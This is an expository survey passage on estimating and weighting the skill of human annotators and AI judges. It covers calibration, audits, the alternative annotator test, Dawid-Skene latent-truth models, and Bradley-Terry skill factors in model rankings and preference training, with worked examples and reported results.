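The full panel of 53 judges did better in every comparison except one on LLMBar, where the best ten judges did slightly better. On JudgeBench, the full panel also beat a panel with one judge from each of nine model families. Li's explanation is that a weak judge's dissent can be a sign that a question is difficult.

That explanation is plausible, but the numbers are suspiciously low. Log loss is an average over pairs, and each wrong verdict contributes at least 0.69, so a log loss of .016 on JudgeBench means the calibrated panel was wrong on at most 2.3% of pairs. Before calibration, the same panel was wrong on 26%. A curve that only reshapes one score should not be able to correct nine out of ten mistakes. It could if the data listed the correct answer in the same position in nearly every pair, because the curve could then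 favour that position regardless of the votes. Even a simple majority gets down to .023 after calibration, which fits this possibility. If that is what happened, the comparison in the table is poor evidence about the value of weak judges.

The results before calibration don't have this problem, and they show pruned panels beating full ones on both RewardBench and JudgeBench. On RewardBench, the best five judges were right 95.9% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the full panel, and had about half the log loss. A developer who only needs to pick the better answer therefore has some reason to drop weak judges. One who needs probabilities should calibrate whichever panel they choose, and compare the full and pruned panels on fresh gold questions.

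Li's data also show that the Bayesian correction stops mattering when each judge has answered enough gold questions. With about 175 per judge on JudgeBench, Bayesian and plain log-odds weights were equally accurate.

### Auditing annotators when preferences differ

Preference pairs often have no trusted answer, so the usual way to check whether an annotator is paying attention is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how many pairs the expert would have to inspect. In their model, an annotator judges a certain share of pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, even an ideal test needed roughly 100 to 500 inspected pairs per annotator to distinguish careful from careless work with reasonable reliability. They point out that a company that could afford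 this could hire the experts to do the annotation instead.

The number of pairs an audit needs depends on how divided people are. Suppose 95% of people prefer the same answer in every pair, and the expert is typical. A careful annotator then agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs agrees 82.4% of the time. About 190 pairs are enough to tell them apart with a 5% risk of error in either direction. If people instead split 60 to 40, the two agreement rates are 52.0% and 51.6%, and the audit needs about 170,000 pairs.

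Attention checks should therefore use pairs with an obvious answer. But success on obvious pairs doesn't show skill on difficult ones, so the developer needs separate gold questions to set the weights.

Liu and Wang's team recommend repeating some pairs instead, as Ghafouri and colleagues do. This avoids penalising people for unusual tastes and needs no expert. It works well if careful people rarely change their minds. If they repeat their verdict 95% of the time, about 110 repeated pairs are enough for the same comparison. If they repeat it only 68% of the time, as the participants did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the developer needs about 1,900.

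### Comparing people and AI judges fairly

To divide weight between people and AI judges, the developer needs to measure both in the same way, most simply by giving them the same gold questions. When there are no trusted answers, researchers usually report how often an AI judge agrees with people, a figure that is easy to misread.

A judge's low agreement with an expert may reflect a hard task. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an AI judge classified how far a chatbot had revised its claims after a user disagreed. Its agreement with an expert was .52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two people agreed with each other only slightly more, at .54.

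An AI judge's measured agreement with people also depends on whose labels it is compared with. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three AI judges with two human annotators. The judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with the other on 80% to 90%. The annotators labelled mostly different claims, so differences between the claims may explain part of the gap.

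A high agreement figure can mislead too. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) reports agreement of .72 between a panel of AI judges and the majority of five people, but only .56 among the people themselves. This doesn't show that the AI panel was better than a person, because a majority is a more reliable standard than an individual. Suppose five people are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent mistakes. Any two of them would agree on 68% of questions, while a sixth person of the same skill would agree with the majority of the five on 77%.

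The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues designed, removes this advantage by holding the AI judge and each person to the same standard. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The developer sets aside one annotator, say Ana, and checks whether she or the AI judge agrees with more of the remaining annotators on each item. A tie counts in favour of both. The developer then repeats this for every other annotator.

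Suppose Ana and the AI judge tie on 70 of 100 items, the AI judge does better on 18, and Ana does better on 12. The AI judge is then at least as good as Ana on 88% of items, and Ana is at least as good as the AI judge on 82%. Because human work costs more, the developer subtracts an allowance from Ana's figure before comparing the two. Calderon and colleagues suggest 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. The developer then uses a statistical test to check whether the AI judge's figure is reliably higher than Ana's reduced one. In this example it is, so the AI judge "wins" against Ana. The AI judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for making several comparisons.

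An AI judge can pass the test without being more accurate than people. Without the allowance, the AI judge's lead over Ana would be too small to rule out luck. The test also favors a judge that always predicts the majority's verdict, so an AI judge loses marks when it avoids an error the annotators share. It can also reward a judge for giving the most common score indiscriminately. In one dataset, people gave summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time, and a weak model passed mainly because it gave the top score just as readily. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight to counter this.

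They also describe a version for questions with trusted answers, in which the developer drops the allowance and counts how many people the AI judge beats. Suppose the AI judge scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The AI judge beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people. The individual scores are more useful than either summary for setting weights, because the developer wants to give the first two people more weight than the AI judge and the third much less.

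### Where AI judges did better in 2026

The original test needs enough items from each annotator, which many datasets don't have. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), the broadest recent comparison, draws three human verdicts for each item, replaces one with the AI judge's verdict and measures how the panel's agreement changes. An AI judge passes if the developer can be confident that disagreement rises by no more than 10%.

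The study covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, AI judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets.

In 49 of the 71 passing cases, replacing a person with the AI judge raised the panel's agreement. This suggests the AI judge was closer to the annotators' shared view than a typical annotator was. Every text model raised agreement on opinions in restaurant reviews. On MultiPref, the preference dataset with expert and ordinary annotators, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from .28 to .33, while GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to .24. No model passed on the datasets about persuasion and loneliness. On loneliness, agreement among people was .90, and adding even the best AI judge cut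 it to .61.

Agreement does not establish accuracy, but accuracy can be checked directly on CIFAR-10H, a dataset of small pictures with known contents. People label these pictures correctly 94% of the time on average. Omar and colleagues found that 9 of 45 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person. Eight of those nine passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Passing may not match accuracy this closely on tasks where people are often wrong.

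The test also means little when people barely agree. In simulations, an AI judge that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below .1. Several of the preference datasets for generated images, video and speech were near or below that level. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least .2.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) also reports favourable results, from testing AI models on marking students' exam answers in economics and medicine. For 90 of the 103 marking criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed the alternative annotator test. But the researchers tried about 56 combinations per criterion, and only 42% of all combinations passed. The best of 56 will look better than it is because its result partly reflects luck, just as a judge who gets lucky on ten gold questions gets too much weight. A developer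 who picks an AI judge this way should test it again on new items before setting its weight.

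## Estimating skill without an answer key

Writing gold questions takes expert time, and for some kinds of question nobody has trusted answers. But if several judges have labelled the same items, a developer can estimate their skill from their votes alone. Suppose an expert is right on 95% of yes-or-no items and four other judges are right on 60%, with independent mistakes. The expert agrees with each of the others on 59% of items, while any two of the others agree on only 52%. The developer can therefore identify the expert, without knowing any correct answers, as the judge the others agree with most often.

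Latent-truth models estimate the unknown correct answers and the judges' skill together, using only the votes. The estimates can be very good when judges make mistakes independently, but if some judges share the same mistakes, the models can give those judges the most weight.

### Dawid and Skene's model

The best-known latent-truth model comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) is about measuring how often clinicians made errors in patient records when the true answers were unavailable. In one of its examples, according to *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988), five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

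In the model, every item has one true label, which nobody observes, and a share π_c of the items has true label c. Each judge i has a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities h_i(v|c) that the judge gives verdict v when the true label is c. For yes-or-no items, the whole table follows from how often the judge says yes when the true label is yes and how often the judge says no when it is no.

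The model assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for all items with the same true label, and that the judges' votes are independent given the true label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the second assumption the key one, and describes the model as a simplified version of reality that has proved very useful.

If the developer knew the confusion matrices, finding the labels would be easy. The best choice, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out, is the label c with the largest value of

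log π_c + Σ log h_i(v_i|c), summed over the judges

For two equally common labels and judges who are equally accurate on both, this is the log-odds rule. And if the developer knew the true labels, it could count each judge's mistakes, as with gold questions. Since it knows neither, it alternates between the two calculations. This is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm:

1. Guess the labels, for example by majority vote. Let q_j(c) be the current probability that item j has the label c.
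2. Estimate the judges' error rates as if those probabilities were right (the M-step). π_c is the average of q_j(c) over all items. h_i(v|c) is the sum of q_j(c) over the items on which judge i voted v, divided by the sum of q_j(c) over all the items judge i labelled.
3. Recompute the labels from the error rates (the E-step). q_j(c) is proportional to π_c times the product of h_i(v_ij|c) over the judges, where v_ij is judge i's vote on item j. The developer scales these values so that they add up to 1 for each item.
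4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure". In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out that each round raises the likelihood (the probability of the observed votes under the model), but different starting guesses can lead to different final answers. To get a better starting guess, they split the judges into three groups, estimate each group's average confusion matrix from how the groups' votes occur together, and use the result to estimate each judge's matrix. They prove that, under some conditions, a single round of EM from this starting guess is close to the best any method can do.

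### One round by hand

Suppose three judges, Amy, Ben and Cora, label five items.

| Item | Amy | Ben | Cora | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | no | no | yes | no |

The algorithm starts from the majority labels, so the share of yes items is 3/5. Amy and Ben match the majority on every item, so their estimated accuracies are all 1. Cora says yes on two of the three yes items and no on one of the two no items, so her estimated accuracies are 2/3 and 1/2. In the first round, overall estimated accuracy is 1.0 for Amy and Ben and 0.6 for Cora.

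The next step recomputes the labels. On item 4, Amy and Ben voted yes and Cora voted no:

- yes: 3/5 × 1 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/5
- no: 2/5 × 0 × 0 × 1/2 = 0

The probability of yes is therefore 100%. The other four labels don't change either, so the algorithm stops after one round. Amy and Ben now have infinite weight and Cora's votes have no influence, although nobody has checked any of the answers.

Adding imaginary answers to each judge's record helps here, as it did with short gold-question records. If the developer adds one right and one wrong answer for each label, the probability of yes on item 4 falls to 92%.

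A more cautious start leads to the same scores. Suppose the developer begins with the vote shares (67% yes on item 4), gives each judge a single skill for both labels, and treats the labels as equally common. Cora's estimated skill then falls from .73 in the first round to .62 in the second and .60 in the third, while Amy's rises from .87 to .97 and then to nearly 1. The gap widens without any new votes because higher scores for Amy and Ben make their labels look more certain, which raises their scores again.

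### Three explanations for the same votes

These votes have at least three possible explanations. The most obvious is that Amy and Ben are careful and Cora is careless. Cora could also be right on all five items, in which case Amy and Ben made the same mistakes on items 4 and 5, perhaps because Ben copies Amy or because both are versions of one AI model. Or all three could be right every time, but by different standards. When asked whether an answer is harmful, for example, Amy and Ben may check it against a written policy while Cora thinks of what a child might do with it.

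If the algorithm starts from Cora's votes instead of the majority's, it identifies her as the expert, scoring the judges 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, and stops there. Under the model, however, this solution makes the observed votes 27 times less probable than the first one does, because two independent judges who are each right only 60% of the time would rarely give identical verdicts on all five items.

That factor of 27 depends entirely on the assumption of independence. If Ben copies Amy, his votes follow from hers, and the two accounts give the observed votes exactly the same probability. Even with more items of the same kind, the votes couldn't show whether Amy and Ben agree because they are both right or because Ben copies Amy.

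Walter and Irwig describe a real case with the same ambiguity. Three experienced readers checked chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining around the lungs. A latent-truth model gave similar estimated error rates for the first and third readers and higher ones for the second.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms among healthy men | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
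| Missed cases among affected men | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |

Walter and Irwig note that the second reader may be less accurate or may be using different diagnostic criteria, but that correlated errors between the other two could also explain the results. The explanation matters for individual patients. With these error rates, a man flagged only by the first reader has a 27% chance of having the condition, compared with 6% for each of the 59 men flagged only by the second. If the second reader was noticing something the others had learned to overlook, the model gives too little weight to the evidence for it.

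### What the votes can determine

Even if judges are independent, their votes don't always determine their skills. The votes identify the skills if no other set of skill values would produce the same pattern of votes across an unlimited number of items.

**Number of judges.** With three yes-or-no judges, the model has seven unknowns: two error rates for each judge and the share of yes items. Three judges can produce eight patterns of votes, and the frequencies of seven fix the eighth, so there are just enough frequencies to estimate the unknowns. Two judges give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns. Four judges give 15 for nine, and the developer can use the surplus to test whether the model fits. Walter and Irwig warn that this test may miss real violations, and that a poor fit can have causes other than shared mistakes.

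Estimating skill also requires at least three judges who aren't just guessing. In *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, Bonald and Combes (2016) show this with a simpler model in which each judge is equally accurate on both labels. They rescale skill p to a reliability of 2p − 1, so a judge who guesses has a reliability of 0. For two independent judges, the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree equals the product of their reliabilities. If everyone else guesses, this product is all we can learn from the votes. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time then can't be distinguished from a pair with skills of 90% and 72.5%, because both pairs agree on 68% of items.

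With three informative judges, the developer can separate the skills. If C_ij is the difference between agreement and disagreement for judges i and j, then

(reliability of judge k)² = C_ik × C_jk / C_ij

In the example, C is 1 for Amy and Ben and 0.2 for Cora with either of them. Cora's squared reliability is 0.2 × 0.2 / 1 = 0.04, so her reliability is 0.2 and her skill is 0.6. The same formula gives Amy and Ben a skill of 1.0. This method needs no starting guess or repeated rounds, but it too assumes independence, so it leads to the same conclusion about Cora.

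**Judges must be better than chance on average.** The formula gives only the square of a judge's reliability, so it can't distinguish a judge who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 20% of the time. The votes would look the same if every true label were flipped and every judge's skill p were 1 − p. Bonald and Combes rule out this flipped case by assuming that the judges' average reliability is above zero, which still allows individual judges to be worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues similarly require the correct answer to be more common than any particular wrong answer within each of their three groups, but not for every member.

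**Overlap.** The developer can compare two judges only on items that both have labelled, but not every judge has to label every item. Walter and Irwig describe a study of tuberculosis tests in which every patient took the same first test and one of two others, chosen at random. With some repeat tests, this gave just enough information to estimate all the error rates. If two pools of annotators share no items, each pool has to meet the conditions on its own.

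Developers need more data when labels are sparse or the best judges are less reliable. In Bonald and Combes's analysis of hard cases, the number of items needed grows with the inverse square of the share each judge labels. If each judge labels a quarter of the items instead of half, the developer needs about four times as many items. The number also grows with the inverse fourth power of the reliability of the most informative judges. If their skill is 65% instead of 80%, their reliability halves and the developer needs about 16 times as many items.

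More detailed scales make this worse because they add entries to each judge's full confusion matrix. For five anaesthetists and a four-point scale, the model has 60 error rates and three shares to estimate, and Walter and Irwig expect such estimates to be very unstable except in very large samples. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) also finds that the model can overfit, or fit chance patterns in the data, and proposes letting judges share a confusion matrix. A developer with few ratings from each judge should probably estimate a single skill level for each one, even though this will miss differences such as leniency.

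### Hard items, spammers and changing skill

Dawid and Skene's model treats all items with the same true label as equally hard. GLAD, which Jacob Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, gives each item an easiness b above zero and each judge an ability a. The judge is right with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−ab))

A judge with an ability of 1 is right 95% of the time on an easy item with b = 3, but only 62% of the time on a harder one with b = 0.5. An error on a hard item lowers a judge's estimated ability less than an error on an easy one. In the three-judge example, GLAD could attribute part of the disagreement to the difficulty of items 4 and 5, rather than all of it to Cora.

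In GLAD, the log-odds that a judge is right are a × b, so an item's difficulty multiplies every judge's weight on it by the same number. If both labels are equally common, the side with the greater total ability wins, however hard the item is. Difficulty does affect the ability estimates and how confident the developer should be in the result. It also adds unknowns, and *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that it is unclear when the votes uniquely determine the parameters of models with both item difficulty and annotator ability.

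MACE, which Dirk Hovy and colleagues published in 2013, is designed to detect spammers, meaning annotators who click without reading. In the model, an annotator either gives the true label or "spams", which means picking a label from personal habit regardless of the item. Someone who always clicks yes gets a spamming rate near 100%. With four possible labels, MACE has four parameters per annotator, compared with twelve for a full confusion matrix. But it has no category for honest mistakes. A judge who is right on 60% of yes-or-no items looks the same as one who knows the answer to a fifth of them and flips a coin on the rest. MACE therefore describes careless clicking reasonably well, but is a poor model of an expert who applies a different standard.

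Neither model allows a judge to be good at one subject and bad at another. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for AI judges. It uses a small language model to estimate the probability of each answer from the question's text. In SkillAggregation-X, one version of the method, the text also determines two skill estimates for each judge, one for each possible true answer. Training adjusts all these estimates to predict the judges' votes as well as possible, with a penalty that limits the influence of overconfident judges. The method then uses Bayes' theorem to combine the estimates with the actual votes, again assuming that the judges are independent given the question and the true answer.

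### Anchoring the model with gold questions

A few trusted answers can correct a latent-truth model that started from a wrong majority. The developer fixes q_j(c) at 1 for the known label of each gold question. The model still updates its estimates for the other items in the usual rounds, so it uses both the answer key and the pattern of agreement.

If a trusted source shows that the answer to item 4 is no, and the other items keep their majority labels, all three judges score 0.8 in the first round. If the source also shows that the answer to item 5 is yes, the scores become 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0. Trusted answers to items 1 to 3 would not have changed the scores if they agreed with the unanimous votes. Some gold questions should therefore come from the items on which judges disagree, and easy attention checks rarely cover such items.

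Developers also screen annotators with gold questions before fitting the model. Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) did this when they relabelled VGGSound, a test set of short video clips. They put two gold clips in each batch of 20, discarded batches with scores below 25% on those clips, and merged the remaining labels with Dawid and Skene's method. A threshold that low removes careless work, but most differences in skill remain for the model to estimate.

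### A simulation on product labels

Latent-truth models do very well when their assumptions hold. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, ran a simulation with 12 annotators and 1,500 items. The annotators decided whether a product name belonged to a category, which might mean excluding coconut milk from milk. Five were experts who were right 85% to 97% of the time, five were mediocre (58% to 72%), and two were adversarial (35% to 50%).

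Beskorovainyi compared simple majority voting and Dawid-Skene with a rule that a real labelling system had used. Under that rule, each annotator starts with a weight of 1. The weight rises by 0.1 whenever the annotator agrees with the weighted verdict and falls by 0.1 otherwise, always staying between 0 and 2. The table shows how often each method found the correct label with five votes per item.

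| Annotators | Simple majority | Reliability weights | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two adversarial | .873 | .881 | .944 |
| None adversarial | .911 | .911 | .946 |
| Two adversarial, and all more likely to miss a true "yes" | .841 | .844 | .950 |

The reliability weights barely helped because the weight of anyone who agrees with the verdict more than half the time drifts towards the maximum. The typical expert and the typical mediocre annotator both ended with a weight of 2. Running through the items up to twenty times made almost no difference.

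When mediocre annotators replaced the two adversaries, Dawid-Skene's accuracy lead over a simple majority fell from 7.1 to 3.5 percentage points. Its own accuracy hardly changed, because it had already given the adversaries' votes little influence. The lead was largest when annotators missed true "yes" items more often than they marked true "no" items as "yes", because a confusion matrix, unlike a single weight, can represent this tendency.

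Better labels also produced better classifiers. Beskorovainyi trained a classifier on each method's labels and measured its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. With five votes per item, the score was .970 for simple-majority labels and .988 for Dawid-Skene labels, compared with .997 for perfect labels.

These conditions suit the Dawid-Skene model unusually well, because the simulated annotators made independent mistakes and each cast about 625 votes. The results therefore show how much the model can gain when its main assumption is true, but they are little evidence of how often it is true.

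### Results with real judges

The gains are much less reliable with real people. Bonald and Combes compared several methods on six public datasets with known answers, reducing every task to a choice between two labels. They also removed annotators with fewer than ten labels, because otherwise no method consistently matched a simple majority vote. In the table, EM refers to ten rounds of the algorithm, using the starting point Zhang and colleagues proposed, and the last column shows results for the formula based on three judges.

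| Task | Votes per item | Simple majority | EM | Three-judge formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 39 | 76% | 72% | 82% |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 82% | 83% | 80% |
| Genuine or posed smiles | 8 | 72% | 70% | 74% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 10 | 90% | 84% | 62% |
| Order of two events | 10 | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Relevance of search results | 6 | 86% | 94% | 97% |

EM beat a simple majority clearly on one dataset and by one point on another, tied on a third, and did worse on the other three. A bad start may explain some of the poor results. On the sentence task, EM's accuracy was only 68% after one round and still far below the majority's after ten. Starting from the majority labels might have helped there. Developers still can't assume that a more sophisticated method will beat counting votes, so they should compare the two on gold questions.

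Sun and colleagues ran a similar comparison with AI judges. They used either eight to ten small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, or five larger ones with about 70 billion each. The judges had to spot invented facts in dialogue (HaluEval), decide whether answers were true (TruthfulQA), or predict which of two answers people preferred (Chatbot Arena).

| Task and judges | Simple majority | Dawid-Skene | SkillAggregation-X |
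|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, small | 76.2% | 76.8% | 81.1% |
| HaluEval, large | 80.8% | 80.9% | 84.8% |
| TruthfulQA, small | 67.5% | 67.8% | 68.8% |
| TruthfulQA, large | 83.6% | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| Chatbot Arena, small | 63.9% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, large | 70.6% | 70.6% | 70.7% |

Dawid-Skene always matched or beat a simple majority here, but by less than one percentage point. SkillAggregation-X did much better on HaluEval, though not only because of its weights. The small language model that reads the questions reached 78.8% there when Sun and colleagues trained it only on the small judges' majority verdicts, so it could evidently do part of the task itself. With only 1,000 items, their method did not reliably beat a simple majority on the other two tasks.

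The method also needed some trusted answers in practice. On two of the tasks, Sun and colleagues used a small labelled sample to remove judges that were near or below chance. They also used 250 labelled questions per task to choose the model's settings. A developer with that many answers could also use them to look for a single strong judge. On TruthfulQA, the best small model alone was right 69.8% of the time, more often than any of the three combinations.

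Some of the small judges tended to prefer whichever answer came first. Sun and colleagues corrected for this on Chatbot Arena by asking every judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averaging the two judgments. This raised the simple majority's accuracy from 63.9% to 66.3%, about three times the gain from Dawid-Skene weights. After the correction, those weights beat the simple majority by only 0.1 percentage points.

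## Using skill weights in preference training and model rankings

A developer who has estimated annotators' skill can use the estimates to choose a label for each preference pair, then train on those labels as usual. This doesn't help when a pair has only one vote, as most of InstructGPT's comparisons did. It also doesn't produce a ranking of AI models, which requires combining thousands of comparisons between different models. In these cases, the developer can include the skill estimates in the formula that turns votes into scores, or in the loss that trains the model.

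### A skill factor in the Bradley-Terry model

The basic Bradley-Terry formula calculates the probability that A beats B from the gap between their scores, and treats all judges alike. To tell judges apart, the developer multiplies the gap by a factor γ (gamma) that belongs to judge k:

P(judge k prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ_k(a − b)))

A factor of 1 gives the basic formula. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, a judge with a factor of 3 prefers A 95% of the time, compared with 73% for a factor of 1 and 55% for a factor of 0.2. The log-odds that a judge picks the better answer equal the judge's factor, γ, times the score gap, so on any given pair the judges' log-odds weights are proportional to their factors. GLAD has the same form, with an item's easiness in place of the gap.

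The factor also determines how far a vote moves the scores. In the median example, a half-trained reward model scored A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, and a vote for B had a slope of 0.69. With a judge-specific factor γ, the slope is γ times the probability that the model assigned to the opposite verdict. This gives a slope of 0.14 for an annotator with a factor of 0.25 and 1.66 for one with a factor of 2. When two answers are almost equally good, the information in a vote grows with the square of the factor, so a vote from a judge with a factor of 2 carries about as much information as four votes from judges with a factor of 1.

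The idea goes back to Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2013. As *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) explains, Crowd-BT gives each worker a quality η (eta) between 0 and 1. The worker reports the preference that the basic formula would produce with probability η, and the reverse otherwise:

P(worker prefers A) = η · P(A beats B) + (1 − η) · P(B beats A)

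On close pairs, Crowd-BT's η is hard to distinguish from a scaling factor γ. If A leads by 1, a worker with η = 0.8 prefers A 64% of the time and a judge with γ = 0.5 prefers A 62% of the time. If A leads by 8, the worker is wrong 20% of the time and the judge only 2%. Crowd-BT therefore describes people who misclick or misread the instructions, while the scaling factor describes judges who have trouble with fine distinctions.

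### Ranking models with a panel of AI judges

In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) chose the scaling factor because AI judges are rarely adversarial but differ in how well they detect small differences in quality. They estimate the models' scores and the judges' factors together, without trusted answers. Doubling every factor and halving every score would fit the votes equally well, so they set the scale by requiring the factors to multiply to 1. They also allow only positive factors, so a judge that is reliably wrong gets a factor near zero instead of a negative one.

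In simulations where judges differed in skill, the skill-weighted method's 95% confidence intervals contained a model's true score about 95% of the time. The basic formula's intervals contained it less often, and adding comparisons made this worse because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate.

Xu and colleagues then had 18 AI judges compare the answers of 45 models. With judge factors, the average confidence interval narrowed from .211 to .185. Because the scores have no natural unit, this is a gain in precision only if both methods spread the 45 models over a similar range. In another of their tests, with 20 models from Chatbot Arena and 10 judges, the average interval narrowed from .278 to .264, but the distance between the best and worst model shrank from 1.93 to 1.31, so the interval grew from 14% to 20% of that distance.

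The Chatbot Arena test offers better evidence, because people had also ranked the models. The rank correlation with the human ranking (1 means the same order) rose from .970 to .996. GPT-4 moved from third place to first, its position in the human ranking, but its lead over Claude-v1 was only .003, far less than the uncertainty in either score.

Judge factors should help most when a few good judges share a panel with many poor ones. Xu and colleagues tested this with two judges they considered strong and six they considered weaker. With judge factors, the rank correlation with a reference ranking rose from .83 to .92. But the reference was their own weighted ranking of the full data, which gives the weighted method an advantage. The two strong judges got factors of 3.51 and 2.91, and the lowest factor was 0.05. One of the six other judges got 2.84, so the factors estimated from the votes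 did not match the researchers' division of the judges into stronger and weaker.

Both strong judges come from the same company, Moonshot AI. If they share mistakes, the method may treat their agreement as skill. Xu and colleagues assume that judges' errors are independent. They also say that a factor measures how closely a judge follows the estimated ranking, not whether the judge is objectively correct.

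In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a similar model, BT-sigma, which divides the gap by a judge-specific number σ (sigma) instead of multiplying it, so a small σ means a sharp judge. They also use judges' stated probabilities, such as a 70% chance that A is better, and average the results of asking in both orders.

Eight small open models compared 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles (SummEval) and six replies in each of 60 conversations (Topical-Chat). The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100.

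| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 45.2 | 54.6 |
| Bradley-Terry with equal judges | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| BT-sigma | 50.5 | 59.8 |

Most of the improvement over averaging came from fitting a single consistent ranking. The judge factors added only 1.1 and 1.3 points. On SummEval, the best judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 50.4 by itself, so the other seven judges added almost nothing. Without human scores, though, a developer couldn't have been sure which judge to pick.

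On SummEval, a judge's sharpness (1/σ) had a correlation of .72 with its agreement with people and .90 with its consistency, which Qian and colleagues measured by how rarely it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. A judge that always prefers the longer summary never produces such a cycle, so it could be rated as sharp despite its bias toward length. A judge that states extreme probabilities can also look sharper than a more cautious one that picks the same winners. Qian and colleagues warn that better agreement with people doesn't mean their method has removed biases that the judges share.

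### Annotator factors in reward models

A reward model can use the same factor, but most annotators cast too few votes for a reliable individual estimate. PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings, has 1,500 annotators. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) extracts 42,306 preference pairs from it, or about 28 per person, and predicts each annotator's factor, which the paper calls rationality, from traits such as age, education, religion and location.

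Compared with the baseline groups, being aged 55 to 64 added 0.28 to the factor, living in the United States added 0.16, and being somewhat familiar with language models added 0.20. Fluent English added only 0.01. Under this model, an older American's vote moves the scores more than the same vote from a younger person elsewhere, if their other traits match. This weighting repeats Mill's shortcut of judging individuals by their group, which is harder to justify here because the developer has each person's votes.

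"Rationality" is also a misleading name for the factor. The model learns one reward score for everyone, so a group with different tastes gets a low factor even if its members choose carefully. The reported margins of error are probably too small, because the method treats the pairs as independent even though each annotator supplied many of them.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates individual differences on PRISM more directly. Some people use the whole rating scale from 0 to 100, while others give nearly everything a 70. Raj fits a slope and an offset that translate the reward model's score into each person's ratings. To avoid trusting short records, he pulls each person's estimate towards the average. The person's own estimate gets the weight

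τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance between people and V is the uncertainty in this person's estimate. If τ² is 4 and V is 12, the estimate moves three quarters of the way to the average. This does much the same job as adding imaginary answers to a short gold-question record.

The correction reduced the error in predicting people's ratings by 8.6%. Demographic traits could not replace it, since only gender, of six traits, had a statistically reliable effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in people's offsets. But the correction left the reward model's accuracy on preference pairs unchanged at 68.3%, because a positive slope and an offset can change the gap between two answers' scores but not their order. A developer who wants individual differences to change which answer ranks higher has to account for them while training the reward model.

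Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) do this for DPO, the method that trains the language model directly on preference pairs. Their method, *RE-PO*, gives each annotator a reliability η, as Crowd-BT does, and estimates the probability that each label is correct. Suppose an annotator with a reliability of 80% picks B, and the model in training gives B a 31% chance of being better. The probability that the label is correct is

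(0.31 × 0.8) / (0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2) = 0.64

The model then trains on the label with a weight of 0.64 and on the opposite label with a weight of 0.36. If the model had given B only a 10% chance, the probability would be 0.31, and training would put more weight on the opposite label. Each annotator's new reliability is the average of these probabilities over their labels. An annotator who keeps catching errors that the model misses would therefore get a lower reliability estimate.

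Cao and colleagues report win rates up to 7.0 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4. They also report gains on MultiPref, the dataset with votes from experts and ordinary crowdworkers.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes excluding inattentive users instead of weighting them. Users would see answers from a stronger and a weaker model, their attentiveness would be estimated from how often they favour the stronger one, and only attentive users' labels would be used for training. This is inexpensive, but it would also exclude an attentive user who prefers the weaker model's style.

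### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

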